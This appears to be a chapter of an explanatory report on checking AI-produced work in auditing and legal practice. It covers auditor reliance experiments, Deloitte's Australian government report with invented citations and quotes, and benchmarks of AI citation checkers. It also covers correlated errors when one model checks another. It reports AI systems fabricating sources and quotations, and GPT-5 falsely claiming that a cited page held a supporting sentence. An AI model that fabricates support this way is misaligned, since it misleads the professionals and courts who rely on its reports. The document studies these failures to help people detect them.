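Reviewers can also give a machine's findings too little weight. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found in *Man Versus Machine* that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's accounts when the evidence against the client came from an AI system instead of a human specialist. An earlier version of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail.

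The 170 participants, audit seniors at Big Four firms, assessed how much a fictional bank had set aside for loans that customers might not repay. The bank valued the property behind its loans more optimistically than the audit firm did, and the firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some seniors were told that this evidence came from the firm's specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. Both groups received the same evidence and the same description of its reliability.

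The bank's method for updating the property values also varied. Its staff used their judgment in one version and applied market data uniformly in the other. The table shows the average correction the seniors proposed, in millions of dollars.

| How the bank updated its values | Evidence from specialists | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judgment | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Market data | 19.8 | 11.2 |

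The bank's estimate looked more objective when it used market data, although management could still choose the data that suited it. In that case, senior auditors who received evidence from an AI system proposed a correction 43% smaller than those who received the same evidence from specialists. The two groups rated their source as similarly credible, at 5.6 out of 7 for the AI system and 5.9 for the specialists. A firm that only asked its auditors whether they trusted the system wouldn't have noticed the problem.

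The result is somewhat fragile. The combined effect of source and method was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded 29 people who had answered questions about the case incorrectly. Only 4% of the seniors had used AI on an audit, so auditors who use it every day might react differently.

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, found signs that auditors discounted evidence from a system when its explanation was less specific, so more specific explanations may reduce this discounting. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found that people penalize algorithms for errors more than they penalize humans.

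In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from AI alone with advice from people and AI together. Their results went against the concern that people would inefficiently override the AI.

Accountants followed AI in one study and auditors discounted it in another, perhaps partly because both groups chose the easier answer, whatever they thought of AI. An accountant who accepts a suggested category can move on to the next transaction. An auditor who accepts evidence against a client has to argue with the client's managers, who in the auditing experiment did not want a correction.

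A firm that tests its reviewers only with planted errors would miss this problem, because a reviewer who rejected everything the AI produced would get a perfect score. The firm should also include correct AI findings that a client disputes, and count how many of them reviewers dismiss.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which it uses to enforce conditions on welfare payments. Deloitte's final report was dated July 4, 2025. In August, the Australian Financial Review reported that it contained multiple errors, which a researcher named Rudge had spotted, according to Fortune (2025).

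In a letter on September 2, Deloitte (2025) said its team had used AI for two finishing tasks just before issuing the report. One was shortening a summary of a court case. The other was completing and formatting the citations, for which the team gave the AI its full list of sources.

The journalist's questions, included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025), listed two books and an article that Deloitte's report cited but that did not appear to exist. The report cited one of the books on five pages. It also gave the wrong title for a real article. According to the journalist, that article was about welfare conditions, but the report used it to support a point about software design. Deloitte later also removed invented quotations attributed to a federal judge.

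Deloitte wrote in a September letter that its staff had been trained to check AI output against the sources, and had reviewed the output but missed some errors. Six weeks later, its chief executive apologized in a second letter (Deloitte, 2025), admitting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte did not say in either letter whether anyone had tried to look up the sources.

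The team could have checked the report much more quickly by comparing its references with the complete list of sources they had given the AI. Software can do this in seconds and would have flagged any book that wasn't on the original list. People may not think to check after a formatting task, because formatting isn't supposed to change the content.

The client also had a possible clue in the footnotes' broken links, which an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) reported to Deloitte on July 1 as "formatting issues". Links can break for innocent reasons, but someone looking for the correct address would have had to find the source.

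Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a full review, and the firm issued a corrected version on September 26. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. This may be true of the technical findings, since the firm used a separate AI tool, with the department's consent, to analyze the system's code. But readers who can't check the code have to trust that the firm was careful, and the false references are a good reason to doubt that it was.

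The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained that Deloitte had not told it that AI caused the errors, and asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte gave a partial refund. The report needed more corrections in February 2026, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), so even the second review may have missed something.

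### Binding rules and advice

The PCAOB's existing standards apply to auditors of US public companies whether or not they use AI, and these standards make the engagement partner responsible for the whole audit. A firm that files a model's unclear notes unedited could fail to meet AS 1215, the standard on workpapers.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, published more specific advice in October 2026. According to *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026), partners should understand the AI tools their teams use, confirm that the firm has approved them and ensure that staff use them properly. Firms should also assess whether each team has the necessary skills, and plan how the team will use AI on a particular audit. The advice is a practice aid, so departing from it doesn't in itself break a rule.

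Deloitte's report shows the limits of approving tools, although it wasn't an audit of financial statements. One of the two tools the team used for the finishing tasks was Deloitte's own AI platform, and everyone on the team had received training. The AICPA's advice on proper use would have helped only if someone had turned it into a specific check, such as comparing the references before and after the AI formatted them.

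AI could undermine the separation of duties that FDIC examiners look for at banks. Suppose a bank has an AI agent enter payments and a clerk approve them. If the clerk also writes the agent's instructions, one person controls both steps, even though they look separate. The bank could fix this by having someone else control the agent's instructions and access.

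## Using software to check AI drafts

Software can do some of the checking that lawyers and auditors now do by hand. It is best at the mechanical parts of a cite-check and less reliable at steps that require judgment.

### The steps of a cite-check

A typical American citation is *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). It gives the name of the case, the volume and first page of the printed decision, the page that supports the point (767), the court and the year. A full check has up to five steps:

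1. Does the source exist? A decision has to begin on page 762 of volume 997.
2. Does the name match? That decision has to be *Aves v. Shah*.
3. Is the page right? The supporting passage has to be on page 767.
4. Is the quotation exact?
5. Does the source support the point?

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the false citations in real court filings into five types, one for each step in checking a citation. Their companion article, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, explains that a database lookup can settle the first two steps, but the other three require the text of the decision.

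If software has the text of a case, it can check a quotation by searching for the words, as long as it allows for brackets and omissions. It can check the page number the same way if the text includes page numbers and the brief quotes the passage. The fifth step, checking whether the case supports the brief's point, needs judgment because a case can discuss the right subject without supporting the point.

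A lookup also depends on how complete the database is. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from older appeal briefs in CourtListener, a free collection of US court decisions, and the lookup failed for 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of those identified the decision by a number from Westlaw or Lexis, which are paid services. A failed lookup is therefore a reason to search elsewhere, since the case may still be real.

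### How many errors an AI agent finds

To test AI checkers, Liu and colleagues put together 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI, and planted errors in half of them. Language models wrote the other 300, each stating what a case had decided, and the researchers checked these against Westlaw. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations were wrong.

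They also built an AI agent that lists every citation, quotation and legal claim in an excerpt and marks each one as correct, false or pending. At each step, the agent takes an action, such as looking up a citation, searching a decision or searching the web, then updates the list. It has up to 30 steps per excerpt.

On the 390 excerpts set aside for testing, the agent running GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. GPT-5 without the agent's tools found 58.2%.

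| Error | What can settle it | Share found by the GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Database lookup | 100% |
| The name belongs to another case | Database lookup | 100% |
| Wrong page | Text with page numbers, sometimes judgment | 53% |
| Altered quotation | Text search | 95% |
| The case does not support the point | Judgment | 83% |

The agent did worst on page numbers partly because free databases often leave them out. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

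GPT-5's precision was only 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. This lowered its F1, which combines precision and recall, to 55.0%. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a higher F1 of 68.8%. Its precision was 76.1%, but it found only 62.8% of the errors.

These precision figures would be lower for a careful brief, which would contain fewer errors than the test, where about a quarter of the citations were wrong. If the 390 excerpts resemble the full set, GPT-5 raised about 0.4 false alarms per correct citation and Opus 4.8 about 0.06. The table applies those rates to a brief with 30 citations, one of them wrong, and assumes a lawyer takes 8 minutes to check each flag.

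| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the wrong citation | 84% | 63% |
| False alarms | about 12 | about 2 |
| Time to check the flags | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20 minutes |

Checking all 30 citations by hand would take 4 hours. Both tools would save time, but a lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would miss the wrong one 16% of the time with GPT-5 and 37% of the time with Opus 4.8. For a court filing, checking GPT-5's extra false alarms is probably worth the time. However, a lawyer who keeps finding false alarms may start to dismiss flags too quickly.

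Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Opus 4.8 flagged 11%. The stronger models often searched for other evidence that a cited case existed, such as a later decision quoting it.

GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes after repeating the same failed search. The excerpts typically contained only two citations, while the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. A firm would need to check that the tool had finished and treat anything still pending as unchecked.

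The agent found more than ten human errors in the original briefs, including a citation to volume 216 instead of volume 276. A tool that catches such errors would be useful even for briefs written without AI.

### Whether newer models invent fewer citations

Liu and colleagues also tested how often ChatGPT invents citations. They took 92 drafting requests, based on real filings that contained AI errors, and gave them to eight versions released between late 2023 and late 2025, each the default for free users at the time. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or had a different name.

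The rate of false citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with early versions of GPT-4o in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would have a 31% chance of including at least one false citation at the 1.23% rate and an 87% chance at the 6.57% rate. Newer models also tended to cite more cases per document, and lesser-known ones, which makes checking slower.

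A newer model can therefore be worse at a particular task. But GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so the result doesn't show that the rate is still rising. The rate may have fallen since, as Charlotin's count of new court cases did.

### Checking whether a real case supports the point

Checking whether a brief misrepresents a case is the hardest step to automate, and it may be harder than the 83% in the table suggests. About 60% of the misrepresented cases in the Princeton test came from mistakes by older language models, which may be easier to spot than a subtle error in a good brief.

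*Is this Citation on Point?* tested a subtler error by giving 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a passage and the page that the passage cited. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

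For example, one passage quoted a decision about a casino company for the point that statements must be "analyzed in context". The test replaced the correct page with one about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrongly reported that the page contained a similar sentence.

GPT-5 invented support like this in about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed. When the missed passage included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught those errors, so a firm should run one before asking a model whether a case supports the point.

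Telling the models to check the exact page helped them catch more wrong pages, but it also led them to flag more correct citations. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 73% of the wrong pages, up from 60%, and wrongly flagged 20% of correct citations, up from 13%.

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reports much better results on an easier task. Demir and Canbaz gave seven models a full decision from New York's highest court and a one-line description of it, and asked whether the decision supported the description, contradicted it or did neither. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, though Demir and Canbaz had also used it to help build the test.

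The models accepted 4% of the descriptions that the decision contradicted, but 15% of those it did not address. Sometimes they relied on their general legal knowledge and accepted a description that was true but missing from the decision. A lawyer could make the same mistake, so a checker should have to point to the supporting passage.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Huang and colleagues tested on audit workpapers, are newer than all these models and may well do better.

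### Helping people find errors

Software can also help a person review work while leaving the final decision to them. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. If the person being sued doesn't respond, the company suing them can ask for a default judgment. Court staff must then check that the company's paperwork meets the legal requirements, with about four minutes per case.

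Worledge and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that assesses whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the evidence. Before the assistant writes its explanation, software searches the original filing for each quotation or table and discards any it cannot find. This prevents invented quotations, but the assistant can still draw a wrong conclusion from a real one.

In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training. Those with the assistant were right on 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements and took 25.9% less time. Adding up the results for the individual requirements gives the following totals:

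| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |
| False alarms on the same requirements | about 128 | about 70 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students who used the assistant also found eight more defects, but that difference could be due to chance. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly.

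The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so the results might differ for court staff. Staff might benefit more because they have less time to search the documents, or they might simply accept more of the recommendations.

For a harder task, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted 36 errors in an AI-written paper about a protein research project that an AI system had carried out. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find problems. Four of them had an audit agent that could search the project's records and answer questions about them.

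| | Paper and code only | With the audit agent and records |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Planted errors found per person, out of 36 | 0.25 (0.7%) | 3.5 (9.7%) |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but it may not be due entirely to the agent, because the group without it also lacked the research records and had to work without AI. Even the group with the agent missed about 90% of the planted errors, though an hour was short for a long technical paper and the researchers had removed the easiest errors beforehand.

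Another test suggests that access to DiscoveryAgent's records makes checking much more accurate. An AI auditor looked for 25 altered claims among 50 taken from a research report. Its F1 was 0.965 when it could search the records and 0.268 when it had only the report, a score so low that it must have missed most of the altered claims.

The auditor also did worse with two other systems' records, where the evidence was harder to find. For instance, only three of six audits noticed that a figure of 44.3% had become 58.7%. The change was hard to spot because the summary only pointed to another file that contained the right number. This supports the audit rule that a workpaper should let an outsider trace the work. A company that wants to check an AI system's analysis later should have the system save its sources, calculations and failed attempts as it works.

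### Why a second model may make the same mistakes

Many companies have one model check another's work. This works well only if the two models make different mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, often through similar training methods, so they may share misconceptions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

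Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong and a second model also gets 40 of them wrong. At the 60% rate, the two give the same wrong answer on 24 of those 40, so comparing their answers will not reveal those errors. At 33%, the comparison would miss about 13.

More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. After allowing for factors such as accuracy, two models from the same company shared only about 2 percentage points more of their errors than two from different companies in the first set, and 7 in the second. Switching to another company's model may therefore help less than people expect.

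Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever they would have given the same one. A company that estimates an AI system's error rate this way should first compare the grader's decisions with human-checked answers.

These models were from 2025 or earlier, and some wrong answers are easy mistakes for both models and people. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a reviewer needs. The measure is based on questions that at least one of two models got wrong, since the second model is useful only if it exposes the first one's errors.

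The legal test by Demir and Canbaz allows a similar comparison. The middle column of the table shows how many of the 3,396 descriptions several models would have misjudged if each had kept its error rate but their errors had been independent.

| Models that were wrong, out of seven | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | about 51 | 290 |
| Four or more | about 4 | 158 |
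| Five or more | fewer than 1 | 75 |
| All seven | 0 | 8 |

Demir and Canbaz are optimistic about combining models, because all seven were wrong on only eight descriptions. But a majority vote could be wrong whenever four or more models are, which happens on up to 4.7% of descriptions, while Gemini 3 Flash alone was wrong on about 3%. It would be safer to have a person check every description on which the models disagree. That person would see nearly all the errors, but also more false alarms.

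A company can make a second check more independent by having the checker start from the original sources, not the first model's summary. It also helps to use a different method, such as a database lookup, a text search or a program that adds up a column of figures, because these aren't prone to the same errors as a language model.

The checker also shouldn't see the first answer until it has given its own. For a citation, a second model could read the decision and summarize what the court said about the issue, and a lawyer could then compare that summary with the brief. Like double-entry bookkeeping, this fails if both models misunderstand the source in the same way.

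### What software leaves to people

All five types of error in the Princeton test concern citations that appear in the draft. Software that checks only those citations won't find a controlling case the draft left out. An AI research tool can search for missing cases, but if it finds none, the lawyer can't be sure there are none.

A firm could use old lawsuits to measure how well a tool finds omissions. The firm would pick cases in which the judge relied on an important decision that one side's brief had not cited, then give the tool that brief and see whether it finds the decision. The firm would have to block the tool's access to the judge's ruling and anything written about it.

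A lawyer also has to decide how much weight to give a supporting case. *Is this Citation on Point?* did not test whether a case was binding on the court, how similar its facts were or whether a later decision had overruled it. Paid legal databases track later decisions, but comparing the facts takes judgment.

Software can point out when a case supports one argument in a draft but damages another. Whether to cite the case anyway is a strategic decision that depends on things outside the draft, which may include what the client wants, what the other side already knows and whether the weaker argument is worth keeping.

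A lawyer who signs a filing remains responsible for it, even after checking it with other AI tools, as *Noland* showed. A lawyer can reasonably let software confirm that 30 cases exist, if it saves a link to each one, but should still read the cases that the argument depends on.
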